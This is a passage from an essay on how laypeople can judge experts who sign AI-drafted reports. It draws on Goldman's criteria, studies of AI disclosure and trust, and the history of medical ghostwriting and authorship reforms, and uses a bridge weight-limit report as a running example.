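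Goldman disagrees with Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as blind, because he thinks a novice may have grounds for believing that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement among other experts, the opinion of those who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people who did their own work, so what follows extends his list to experts who sign a model's drafts.

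### What a good argument shows

Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that novices can check from those they cannot. The councillors can find out whether the engineer visited the bridge in March, but not whether her formula suits riveted steel. Novices cannot check most of the premises that matter, so an expert's argument seldom gives them direct grounds for believing its conclusion.

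A debate between experts can give a layperson indirect grounds for believing one of them. If the dairy's engineer has an answer to every point the council's engineer makes, and she has no answer to his, the councillors may infer that he knows more, although they cannot judge any of his answers. Goldman thinks this is real evidence, though not conclusive. He is much warier of quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. Scott Brewer, whom he cites, adds that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people will pay a lot for it. Experts can now buy much of that manner, in writing, with a monthly AI subscription.

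Good answers are evidence of expertise only to the extent that people without expertise struggle to produce them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real expert can rebut all of a rival's points 80% of the time and a bluffer can do so 20% of the time. The expert is then four times as likely as the bluffer to produce a full set of rebuttals. If an AI model raises the expert's figure to 95% and the bluffer's to 80%, the expert is only about 1.2 times as likely to do so. The rebuttals may be better than before, but they give a layperson very little evidence about the expertise of the person who signed them.

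In April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave some members a button that writes a cover letter tailored to the job. Until then, employers had more often contacted applicants whose letters closely matched the job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own lost much of the benefit. Applicants sent most of the AI letters with little or no editing.

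In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from an economic model, and Cui and colleagues saw no change in overall hiring or in the number of completed jobs in the months after the launch. But the simulation gives an idea of how much employers had been learning from the letters.

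Scientific papers show a similar change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The method for spotting AI text almost certainly misses authors who edit heavily, so the papers it picks out probably include too many careless ones. The reversal may therefore be due more to careless drafting than to AI drafting, but readers who cannot tell the two apart cannot use that distinction.

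### When a second expert agrees

The council might ask the county's engineer, who also says 18 tonnes. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how the county's engineer got there, and Goldman shows why with probability theory. Let H be the claim that 18 tonnes is the right limit, and let A and B be the first and second engineers' endorsements of it. Then

odds after both = odds before × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

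The last factor measures what the second endorsement adds once the councillors know about the first. Suppose they start at even odds that 18 tonnes is right, and each engineer, working alone, is four times as likely to endorse that figure if it is right as if it is wrong. One endorsement brings the odds to 4 to 1. A second, independent one multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1.

Now suppose that both engineers asked the same model, and that the model's answer alone gives odds of 4 to 1. If the second engineer passes on the answer whether it is right or wrong, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Her agreement would also add nothing if she repeated the answer only 40% of the time, as long as that rate was the same for right and wrong answers.

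Jennifer Lackey objected that experts are hardly ever like this. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* reports her reply that experts do at least some checking of one another's work, and that any independence makes two endorsements worth more than one. Lackey is right, but it matters how much more they are worth. The reviewer from the earlier arithmetic catches half of a model's wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the right ones. She lets a right answer through 98% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, so her endorsement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.96.

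| Who endorses 18 tonnes | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, working alone | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two engineers, working independently | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two engineers who pass on the same model's answer | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One who passes it on and one who reviews it | 7.8 to 1 | 89% |
| Two who each review it and miss different mistakes | 15.4 to 1 | 94% |

Agreement between two engineers who carefully review the same model's answer is thus nearly as good evidence as agreement between two who never used the model. The condition in the last row is hard to meet, though, because a mistake that fools one trained reader will often fool another. Ten engineers who pass along the answer without reading it provide no more evidence than one who does the same.

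The councillors see the same two signatures in every row but the first. Without knowing any engineering, they can still ask whether the county's engineer took his own readings, whether he had seen the first report, and whether both engineers used a model and, if so, the same one. Goldman argues that a second opinion can add weight if the second expert either bypasses the first one's route altogether or follows it while looking for reasons to reject it. Fresh readings would expose a miscopied plate thickness, but not the error of averaging the readings if both engineers took that calculation from the same model. Even two different models may not be fully independent, since they probably learned from many of the same textbooks.

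Disagreement between experts has become more informative compared with agreement. If the council's engineer and the dairy's engineer used the same model and arrived at 18 and 25 tonnes, they gave it different information, one of them overruled it, or its answers vary from day to day. Asking both engineers to explain the seven-tonne difference would probably teach the council more than getting a third expert's signature.

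### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a licence as another form of agreement. The people who grant it are satisfied that the engineer has mastered the methods and knows the facts they consider basic. Their judgement is about her, and it becomes a poorer guide to her reports once a model does part of the work.

People seem to rely more on reputation and credentials as other signs of competence fail. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and replies from employers rose by 22% as the value of a good application letter fell. Kusumegi and colleagues think that editors and reviewers may similarly come to rely on an author's pedigree and university. That would be hard on newcomers, and it would give credentials more weight just as they become less informative about any particular text. Worsnip describes an existing dilemma: experts defined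 by public status are easy to find but may not deserve belief, while experts defined by reliability deserve belief but are hard to find. AI drafting makes status a poorer guide to reliability, because an engineer can keep her status for years after she stops using the skill that earned it.

AI does less to weaken a layperson's ability to judge experts by their interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A layperson can ask who paid without knowing any medicine, and the councillors know that the dairy paid for the 25-tonne figure. A model does not change this much, because an engineer who wants a particular answer can steer a draft towards it as he once steered his own prose. If anything, his prompts may now reveal that he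 did so, as prompts did in the Watson Grinding trial.

Goldman is more worried about a bias that runs through a whole field, because a novice then has no unbiased expert to compare with the others. Shared AI models could produce such a bias even if the experts have no shared motive. If most engineers' drafts come from two or three models that all lean towards low limits for old steel, every expert the council consults will lean the same way, and asking who paid them won't reveal the bias.

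Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A layperson cannot say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. A layperson can recognize this expertise without learning any astronomy, and can then give some credit to the people that expert trained.

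An expert's track record is weaker evidence of her skill when AI drafts her work, because the record partly reflects the model's skill. Two engineers might each set 100 limits on ordinary bridges with the help of the same model and get 99 right, even if one notices when the model is unreliable and the other signs whatever it gives him. Then each takes on an unusual type of bridge, on which the model errs 31% of the time, as in the earlier example. The first engineer has a good chance of catching an error, but the second will sign it. Records from before language models are no better as a guide, because they show how well an engineer calculated, not how well she reviews. It also makes less sense to trust engineers because a proven expert trained them if they have only ever worked with a model.

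Experts' track records are hard for laypeople to check in any case. Worsnip relates an objection from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that a layperson can't know whether an expert was right in the past without some other way of knowing the answer. Laypeople can see whether a predicted eclipse happened or a repaired car runs, but they usually can't tell that a weight limit is a few tonnes too high.

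### Asking who wrote it

The councillors would have to guess much less if experts said when a model had drafted a text and what it had contributed. Many journals already ask for this. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, and that nearly all of these policies allowed its use but required authors to declare it. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing in their methods or acknowledgments.

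The share of papers that declare AI use rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. But He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that declared it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy on it as in journals without one. Their sample leans towards open-access publishers, and their method cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that it generated, so some authors who declared nothing may not have been required to. He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, or may fear for their reputations. Glynn, a critic quoted in The Scientist, calls the failure to disclose "a lie", though he also blames publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

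Kyle Siler estimated AI use by tracking 228 words that suddenly became more frequent after 2022 in the full text of 7.3 million articles from four publishers. An estimated 57% of the articles from 2025 showed some influence of language models, up from 12% in 2023. The influence ranged from a few turns of phrase to texts that were mostly or wholly generated. If these figures are roughly right, a 2025 article with no AI disclosure still has a nearly 57% chance of having been influenced by AI.

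The estimates above describe large groups of papers. Liang et al. (2025) tested a similar method on batches of papers mixed to contain a known share of AI text, and its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The method works well for measuring a literature, but a council cannot use it to detect AI text in a single report. He and Bu also warn that such methods may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text.

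People do not seem to be very good at recognizing text written by AI. In the Daily Nous discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument, which holds that an expert's own wording is evidence about her evidence, Matthew Braham reported that his colleagues got between 53% and 66% right on a test with short hotel reviews, where guessing would get 50%. Another reader scored 75% without giving it full attention, and objected that hotel reviews are short and all sound alike. Braham agreed that longer and more complex texts are easier to spot, but expects them to become harder. The quiz was informal, and the preprint that Weinberg described suggests that models may do much better than people. A council might therefore soon be able to tell reliably that a model wrote the eleven pages, but it would still have to ask the engineer what she did with them.

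### The price of saying so

Honest experts have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the total as 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

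Trust fell even when the person said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves and, by a smaller amount, among those who liked technology and thought AI accurate. A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the effect to three impressions, none of them directly about whether the work is correct: that the person is not working in the normal way, is less committed to the job, and is presenting something that is not really theirs.

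These three figures come from grading, advertising and design, so the loss of trust could be larger or smaller for a doctor's letter or a bridge report. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures lowered trust and that the amount of detail mattered. Readers wanted more openness, but it could lower their trust in the outlet. Ober also says the loss may fade as AI becomes ordinary.

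An expert who discloses that AI wrote the text she signed loses some amount of trust, d. If she stays silent, she loses none unless somebody exposes her, in which case she loses a larger amount, D, since Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust most of all. On average, she therefore loses less trust by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below d/D. If exposure would lose her twice as much trust as disclosure, she keeps more trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. Better detectors would change this by making exposure more likely. Until then, as Schilke and Reimann also point out, the people who lose trust are mostly those who follow the rules.

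Readers who trust experts less for disclosing AI use are also making a mistake. When an engineer tells the council that a model drafted her report and explains what she checked, she gives it useful information. An engineer who doesn't mention AI is quite likely to have used it too, so trusting him more means preferring the source that gives less evidence.

### Trusting by default

Neil Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues against becoming more suspicious of everyone, using two deceptions among academics. In 2017 and 2018, three hoaxers sent twenty fake papers to journals in gender studies and similar fields. The journals had accepted seven when the hoaxers had to stop. In 2020, a neuroscientist announced that an anonymous anthropology professor on Twitter had died of COVID-19, then admitted that she had invented the professor. Some people who had believed in the professor said afterwards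 that they should have known, but Levy thinks they had behaved properly.

His first reason, taken from Hardwig, is that nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they learn from others. His second is that it is very hard to become only slightly less trusting. People notice warning signs without trying, and this does not harm trust. But most signs are ambiguous, so someone who deliberately looks for deceit will find a nervous speaker shifty and a confident one too smooth, and each discovery makes the next one easier. Since most speakers are honest, a stricter reader also rejects more honest people than liars. His last reason is that the doubt most affects people whom others already believe too little.

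Levy was not writing about AI, but his second and third reasons apply to it almost word for word. A reader who looks for signs of AI will see them in every tidy paragraph, and the doubt would fall mainly on people writing in a second language. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases in output after adopting a language model, 43% to 89% depending on the archive. Writing in English had been especially hard for them, and many may have used the model only to write up their own findings.

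Levy argues that trust by default makes sense unless fraud becomes so common that the harm outweighs the benefit. He names no rate, but we can work one out for reports signed without checking the draft, even though the signer may not be a fraud. If, as before, a wrong weight limit costs the town $1 million, and a second engineer would find any mistake for $10,000, the council should pay for the second opinion when the chance of a wrong limit is above 1%. If 0.5% of checked reports and 4% of unchecked ones are wrong, the overall chance passes 1% when the share of unchecked reports passes 0.5/3.5, or about one in seven.

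That threshold depends heavily on the quality of the model and on the second engineer. If 20% of unchecked drafts are wrong, one unchecked report in 39 is enough to justify the second opinion. If only 1% are wrong, the council can keep trusting the reports even if nobody checks any of them. If the second engineer reviews the same draft and finds only half of the mistakes, his opinion is worth half as much. With the model that gets 4% of drafts wrong, the council should then buy his opinion only once about three reports in seven go unchecked. When less is at stake than a bridge, a layperson can reasonably trust signed reports even if far more of them go unchecked.

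Nobody knows how often experts sign AI-written text without reading it. Retraction Watch reported that one biomedical paper in 277 had an invented reference, but this is a minimum because it counts only visible errors. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, 14.9% of AI-drafted notes went unedited, which may overstate the share that nobody read. The first figure is far below one in seven and the second is slightly above it, so default trust may already be a poor policy for high-stakes decisions, though it still looks like a good one for everyday decisions.

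Levy expects trust to correct itself. People grow warier as they are fooled, and most academics have learned to ignore flattering invitations from journals they have never heard of. The employers on Freelancer.com adjusted in the first month after the cover-letter tool appeared, and the experienced ones adjusted most. They could adjust because they hired often and soon saw how their hires worked out. A council that commissions one bridge report in ten years doesn't get this feedback, and would probably never find out that the limit was wrong.

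## Repairs proposed when companies and large teams wrote scientists' papers

A doctor who prescribed an antidepressant in 1999 because of a journal article was in much the same position as the council. She could not rerun the trial, she would seldom find out if the article had misled her, and she relied on the names at the top of it. Some of those names belonged to academics who joined after a drug company had designed the study, analysed the data and written the first draft. Medical editors have been trying to fix this kind of authorship since the 1980s. Very large research teams had a related problem without anyone meaning to deceive, because so many people did the work that nobody could vouch for all of it.

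### How drug companies had papers written

*Ghost Management* (Sismondo, 2007) describes the extreme form of the practice. A drug company pays a contract research firm to run a trial, analyses the data itself, has professional writers produce a manuscript, and asks academics to serve as its authors. Their names make the research look independent. A medical communication company then steers the paper into a good journal. Sismondo prefers "ghost management" to "ghostwriting" because the writing may matter less than the design of the trial or the choice of statistics.

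Merck used an academic in this way for a trial of its painkiller Vioxx. The published paper left out some participants' deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later told *The New York Times* that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had approached him after it ended. He said "the initial paper was written at Merck" and that he then edited it.

Sismondo's most detailed case is Zoloft, Pfizer's brand of the antidepressant sertraline. A lawsuit gave the psychiatrist David Healy access to a list of 85 manuscripts on the drug that a communication company was coordinating for Pfizer. The list tracked each paper's submission date, the changes the journal wanted and the revision deadline. For some papers, the author was still "TBD" (to be determined). Healy and his colleague Dinah Cattell reported that the articles were uniformly positive about the drug and under-reported its side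 effects. The articles received an average of 20.2 citations each, compared with 7.7 for other articles on sertraline.

Sismondo used the list of 85 manuscripts to estimate how much of the sertraline literature Pfizer had managed. A search for 1998 to 2000 found 479 articles with sertraline as a keyword and 211 with it in the title, so the 85 manuscripts would be between 18% and 40% of the total. The true share is probably a little lower, since not all 85 came out in those years.

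The largest release of documents concerned Prempro, a hormone treatment for menopause. *PLoS Medicine* put 1,500 of them online in 2009 after intervening in a court case. Its editorial, *Ghostwriting* (2009), describes a writing company commissioned to produce a manuscript for academics to sign. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) quotes Adriane Fugh-Berman, who studied the documents and concluded that marketing messages in respected journals had almost certainly helped put millions of women on hormones they had no medical reason to take.

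It's hard to say how common such papers were, because everyone involved had a reason to keep quiet. *Transgression in scientific communication* summarises a survey of authors at six medical journals, in which 11% of articles had a ghost author, someone who did substantial work but was not named as an author. The survey also found that 19% had an honorary author, who was named but had done too little to qualify, and 2% had both. Danish researchers compared the protocols of 44 industry trials with the published papers and found ghost authors in 75% (95% confidence interval 60 to 87). The Danish figure does not depend on what authors were willing to admit, but it also counts unnamed company statisticians who may have had nothing to hide. Both figures concern work from the 1990s.

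### What a ghostwriter knows

Merck's own staff had the data from the Vioxx trial, so the chain behind that paper ended with people who had the evidence, as Hardwig requires. But they worked for a company with a drug to sell, and readers saw someone else's name. An AI draft can fail in the opposite way. The council knows who signed the bridge report, and she may be honest, but perhaps nobody has the evidence for the figure of 18 tonnes.

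A model also has no instructions to favor a sponsor unless its user supplies them, as the engineer in the Watson Grinding trial did when he asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault. Training may bias a model, but the model has no client with an interest in this bridge. If the dairy wants a higher limit, it has to influence the engineer.

A court can question a ghostwriter, and an injured patient can sue the firm that employed her. In *Being the Ghost in the Machine*, Logdberg (2011) describes her almost 11 years as a medical writer and why she stopped. She says she mostly never saw the finished paper and did not care to, so she might not have been able to tell a court much about the science. But a court could have asked her who had hired her and what they wanted. The council can question the model too, but nobody can hold the model responsible for its replies or make it pay damages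 for them.

Ghostwriting thus mainly damages accountability and honesty. Even a repair that fully solved those problems might do little about the main threat from AI drafting, which is to competence.

### Contributors and guarantors

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that medical journals stop naming authors. According to Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?*, a paper would instead list its contributors, the people who had done relevant work, and one or more guarantors, who would take responsibility for the integrity of the whole paper. Sismondo compares such lists to film credits. Readers could see who had run the statistics and who they worked for, and would know whom to blame if the paper was wrong.

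Medical editors adopted a weaker version. When their international committee discussed the idea in 1996, its members were unwilling to give up authorship. They later advised authors to describe their individual contributions and editors to publish the descriptions. Most biomedical journals now list authors as usual and add a contribution statement at the end, which often names a guarantor. The statement in Levy's article on AI authorship names him as sole author and guarantor. The journal *Neurology* went further and required that any paid writer who had produced the first draft be listed as an author.

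There is little sign that these lists ended the practice. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, traced 4,784 papers through the websites of writing and research companies and through corporate documents released after litigation. Only 18% of the papers acknowledged such a company, and 34% listed one among the authors' employers, so at least 48% named no company in either place. Some of those companies may have done something other than write, and Bernisson's software may have missed some names, so the 48% is not a rate of ghostwriting. But contributors choose what goes into a contribution statement, and the companies and academics who arranged ghostwritten papers had strong reasons to leave things out.

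The lists may not change who takes the blame either. Habgood-Coote cites a survey of retractions from the journal *Science* by Brad Wray and Line Andersen, who found that in most cases all the authors had signed the retraction, whether the cause was a mistake or fraud. Coauthors still seem to act as a group when a paper is retracted.

Contribution lists might work better for AI drafting than for papers written by companies, because the engineer is not usually hiding who paid for the work. Her list could credit her with the inspection and thickness readings, and a language model with choosing the reading, calculating the load and writing the text, which she then corrected. Councillors with no engineering training could see that no person is listed for the calculation. The list would not supply the missing competence, but it would show where the gap is, which a signature alone does not. It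 only works if she fills it in honestly, and experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that doing so would lose her some of the council's trust.

A guarantor, one person who answers for the whole work, restores accountability. The idea applies easily to AI drafting but may add little, since the engineer who seals a report is already its guarantor. The role adds more when several people work on a report. If five engineers each draft a chapter with a model, each may assume that a colleague checked the assumptions the chapters share. A guarantor has to find out whether anyone did. But she can't make up for knowledge that the whole group lacks. If nobody in the firm understands metal fatigue, appointing her gives the council someone to hold responsible but doesn't make the report more reliable.

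### The medical editors' criteria

The editors' committee had written its definition of an author in 1985. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* explains that the editors were partly reacting to gift authorship, the custom of listing colleagues as authors when they had done little or nothing. This custom had helped John Darsee, and later Robert Slutsky, to publish many fraudulent papers. When others questioned the papers, some colleagues who had happily accepted the credit disowned the work.

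The current criteria, as Habgood-Coote lists them, require every author to meet four conditions:

1. having done a substantial part of planning the study, or of collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. having written some of the paper, or having improved its substance by criticising a draft;
3. having approved the text that the journal publishes;
4. agreeing to be accountable for the whole paper, which includes making sure that someone looks into any doubt about a part of it and settles the matter.

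The fourth was added later and is the one aimed most directly at people like Darsee's colleagues. Levy thinks it is too strong if it means answering for the whole paper, since often nobody can. If it only means being able to set up a procedure for checking, a research coordinator who had no part in the study would qualify better than most of its authors.

The weak reading is more useful than Levy allows, at least for the bridge. Suppose an engineer who doesn't understand metal fatigue promises the council that a fatigue specialist will look at any question that arises. That promise is worth having, although the council wanted an engineer who already knew the answers.

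Many authors ignore the criteria. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine* reports that 41.9% of the authors surveyed had a coauthor who did only things that should not earn authorship, such as reading over the manuscript or obtaining funds. Only 14.7% thought their paper had an honorary author, so most of those with such a coauthor presumably saw nothing wrong. Among social scientists, *And the credit goes to …* found that about 43% of papers had an honorary author by the medical criteria and about 3% had a ghost author. Social scientists never agreed to follow medical editors' rules, so the 43% may reflect different customs as much as misconduct.

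The criteria can even help conceal ghostwriting. A hired writer who drafts a paper but had no hand in the design or the data fails the first condition, so she doesn't qualify as an author. Bernisson points out that under the medical writing industry's own guidelines, too, a writer "contributes" and belongs in the acknowledgments. The rules are therefore followed when only the academics are listed as authors and remain responsible for the paper, even if the hired writer wrote all of it.

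The word "or" in the first two conditions leaves a gap when AI drafts the text. The engineer meets the first condition because she acquired the data during two days under the bridge, and the second because she revised the model's draft. She also approved the final version and agrees to be accountable, so she meets all four conditions even if nobody asked whether the calculation should use the average reading or the worst. The criteria require each author to have done something, but they do not require someone to have the evidence for each claim, as Hardwig's chain does.

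### Suing the people who lent their names

By 2011 it was clear that nobody was enforcing these rules very strictly. Stern and Lemmens (2011) explain why in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*. Journals earn money from advertising and from selling reprints, including those of ghostwritten articles. Universities are reluctant to punish successful professors, and worry that an inquiry into one ghostwritten paper would raise awkward questions about every head of department who signs his juniors' work. Medical licensing bodies had looked into few cases and imposed no serious sanctions. Bernisson's data add a newer reason to doubt enforcement. Some publishers own writing companies, and one owned by Springer Nature placed at least 119 papers in Springer Nature journals.

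The law professors Stern and Lemmens proposed that readers sue the academics for fraud, which is roughly a knowingly false statement that is made to gain something of value and causes harm. Many journals require authors to sign a form confirming that they meet the editors' criteria. An academic who signs the form after only glancing at a finished manuscript has made a false statement, and gains a publication that may bring promotion, grants and work as an expert witness. Readers lose part of what they paid for. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal prints 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses $1 per such article.

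Because nobody would sue for $1, Stern and Lemmens turn to the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, an American law better known for its use against organised crime. It lets victims sue together and claim triple damages, and it could apply to an academic who put her name on two or more articles about the same drug within ten years. If a journal had 20,000 subscribers (an invented figure), triple damages on $1 each would come to $60,000 per article. Readers would not have to show that they had relied on the false form themselves, only that the journal's editors had.

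Against the companies, they propose a different claim, fraud on the court, which American judges developed in a case about a ghostwritten article. In 1926 the Hartford-Empire Company was trying to patent a method of moulding glass. Its employees wrote an article praising the method and persuaded William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it. Hartford cited the article to the patent office and got its patent. It then sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas, for infringement, lost, and won on appeal, where the court quoted the article. Hazel-Atlas had suspected a trick and interviewed Clarke, who would not admit it. Hartford's role came out years later, when the company had to open its files in an antitrust case. In 1944 the Supreme Court set aside both the judgment and the patent.

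Hartford argued that what the article said was true. This is close to the accuracy view, and the court rejected it, saying "Truth needs no disguise." The judges thought Hartford should have presented the article as its own argument for its patent. An accuracy theorist could fairly answer that a true claim about glass remains true whoever signs it, but the appeal court could not judge the claim unaided. It had given the article weight because Clarke seemed independent, so the false name made the only evidence it could use misleading. A council that believes its engineer worked out the 18 tonnes herself is in a similar position, even if the figure is right. Had it known that the figure came from a model, it could have asked how often the model's figures are right for such bridges.

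It is less clear that the threat of lawsuits would deter anyone. The nearest modern case Stern and Lemmens could cite was one the US government brought against a drug company. The judge ruled only that the allegations, if proved, would be sufficient, and they concerned unsupported claims about a drug more than false authorship. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, published soon afterwards, complained that little had changed and that the documents in several other cases remained under seal.

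Liability restores the norm of stakes by increasing L, the loss from exposure, but it doesn't change p, the chance of exposure. That chance can be low, as when Clarke kept his secret for years from a competitor who was looking for it.

The idea carries over to AI drafting because it depends on a false statement, whoever or whatever wrote the text. The signature must state something definite, though. An engineer's seal on a report may mean only that she answers for it, which is true even if she hasn't read it. If her contract had her certify that she had worked through every calculation, signing without doing so would be a lie told for money, and the council's loss would be most of her fee instead of a dollar. Fraud must also be knowing. An engineer who read the calculation and found it convincing told no lie, and in the studies of doctors many of the wrong answers seem to have got through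 that way.

### Papers that nobody can vouch for

In 2015 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published an improved measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson in a paper that listed 5,154 authors. According to Habgood-Coote, a significant number of them had died by then, and many others had not read it. The collaborations list their members as authors, with no intent to deceive.

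The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla argue that, in research of this kind, accountability itself goes missing. They call the research "radically collaborative", and their examples include medical trials at many hospitals and computer models of the climate. Their argument, as Freedman (2015), in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, and Habgood-Coote report it, goes roughly like this:

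1. Specialists at many institutions divide the work, and nobody has an overview that takes in all of it.
2. Each group has to make choices that the evidence does not settle, such as how much evidence is enough, or which of two possible errors would be worse. It makes them in the light of its own interests and values.
3. These choices disappear into the results, and later nobody can recover them.
4. To be accountable for a study, someone must be able to vouch that there is a coherent justification for how it was designed and carried out.
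5. Nobody can do this for a radically collaborative study, so nobody is accountable for it.

Suppose a trial counts heart attacks at 200 hospitals. Doctors at one hospital record every doubtful chest pain as a heart attack because they worry most about missing a danger, while doctors at another record only the cases they are sure of. The published rate mixes the two policies. The lead author can describe the instructions sent to the hospitals, but she can't say what the rate means as precisely as the paper implies.

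Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) treats ghostwriting as an extension of practices that scientists already accept, while most critics see it as a sharp break with the norms of authorship. If no one can vouch for the most respected kind of trial, a hired writer may be no less able to do so than the official authors. Kukla seems right about competence, but the comparison leaves out honesty, since the 200 hospitals in the example are not hiding a client.

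Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla propose that authorship should mean accountability. They illustrate this with Gaspard de Prony, who organised the production of a huge set of mathematical tables in France in the 1790s. He and a few mathematicians broke the calculations into additions and subtractions for workers who included unemployed hairdressers, and the hairdressers did most of the labour. The philosophers think only Prony, perhaps with his mathematicians, could be the author, because only he could vouch for the tables, defend them and correct them. Where nobody in a project can do this, they think no individual or group can claim to be its author. Kukla adds that finding procedures to restore accountability won't be easy.

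Prony, who designed calculations and left the arithmetic to hairdressers, is a good example for one kind of AI drafting. An engineer who decides how to calculate the load, chooses the worst thickness reading and has a model do the arithmetic is in Prony's position. If she asks the model what the limit should be and signs the answer, she is in the hairdressers' position, because she has supplied some of the numbers and is vouching for a calculation that the model designed.

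Their proposal restores none of the three norms. It withdraws an assurance that nobody could give, which helps readers who would otherwise rely on it. But adopting it for most AI drafts would mean giving up on accountability too early. The choices behind a climate model may be impossible to recover because hundreds of people made them over decades, but the bridge report has eleven pages, and a competent engineer could find its doubtful choices in an afternoon or two. If she signs without looking for them, accountability is missing only because she did not do that work.

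Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, argues that a research team can be held responsible as a team, and asks when its members remain responsible individually. Habgood-Coote notes that holding groups responsible gives them a practical reason to set up their own checks, such as internal peer review. A firm of engineers could set up such checks for AI drafts, and unlike an engineer about to retire, it expects to have a reputation to protect in twenty years. But the council would then be relying on how the firm checks its reports, which it knows even less about than it knows about the engineer.

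Freedman replies to Kukla that the problem concerns what groups can answer for, not what an individual may believe. In her example, she overhears in a shop that Roger Federer has lost a tennis match. The news would upset her so much that she needs more evidence than a stranger's remark, so she rings her partner, who confirms it. Even if both of them turn out to be wrong, her belief was justified. By the same reasoning, a council with a great deal at stake should ask for more than one signature, and is then justified in believing the figure. This seems true, but it only tells the councillors when they can stop asking for signatures. They would still want someone who can explain the figure if a crack appears.

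### Four jobs instead of one author

Habgood-Coote partly agrees with Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla. He accepts that there may be nobody who can answer for a radically collaborative paper, but thinks thousands of people still deserve credit for it. He argues that the word "author" has been used for several conflicting purposes: to give credit for work, identify who is asserting the claims, help readers decide how far to believe them, settle who gets the blame, and supply the rewards that keep researchers working. So he proposes to abolish authors and divide these functions among four roles. His own article lists about forty contributors, and himself as its writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

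He wrote about academic papers, not AI drafts, but his roles fit the bridge report quite well. The table applies them to the version in which the model supplied the 18-tonne figure and the engineer could not judge the calculation.

| Role | What it involves | Who could fill it for the figure of 18 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Having done some of the work | The engineer, for her readings; the model, if the list admits machines |
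| Writer | Pulling the text together, and believing and knowing what it says | Nobody |
| Spokesperson | Organising replies to criticism and deciding on corrections | The engineer |
| Guarantor | Giving one's word that every claim is true | Nobody who knows enough to give it |

Habgood-Coote isn't sure that only humans can deserve credit, and mentions a paper that lists several bonobos as authors. Under his scheme, an AI model could be a contributor without anyone pretending that it is responsible for anything.

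When nobody fits a role, he thinks it can stay empty, the researchers can do more work until one of them qualifies, or a group can take it on. If an engineer left the guarantor's line blank beside the 18 tonnes, the council would know that nobody guarantees the figure. She probably wouldn't leave it blank, since clients pay for a guarantee. But unlike a single signature, a separate guarantor's line makes her either admit the gap or make a specific false claim. A false claim there would also give Stern and Lemmens the definite statement that their kind of lawsuit needs.

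### Repair by audit

All these repairs depend on people filling in forms truthfully. Having someone inspect the forms may not solve this, judging by *The Audit Society* (1997), in which the accounting professor Michael Power studied how auditing spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power argued that inspecting the work itself is usually too expensive and too difficult for an outsider, so auditors examine an organisation's own system for controlling its work. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors can examine. The audit then reassures everyone without showing much about the work, and when it misses a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

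Medical authorship forms support his argument. Guest authors signed them and journals filed them, so an inspector would have found the files in order even though the paper had come from Merck.

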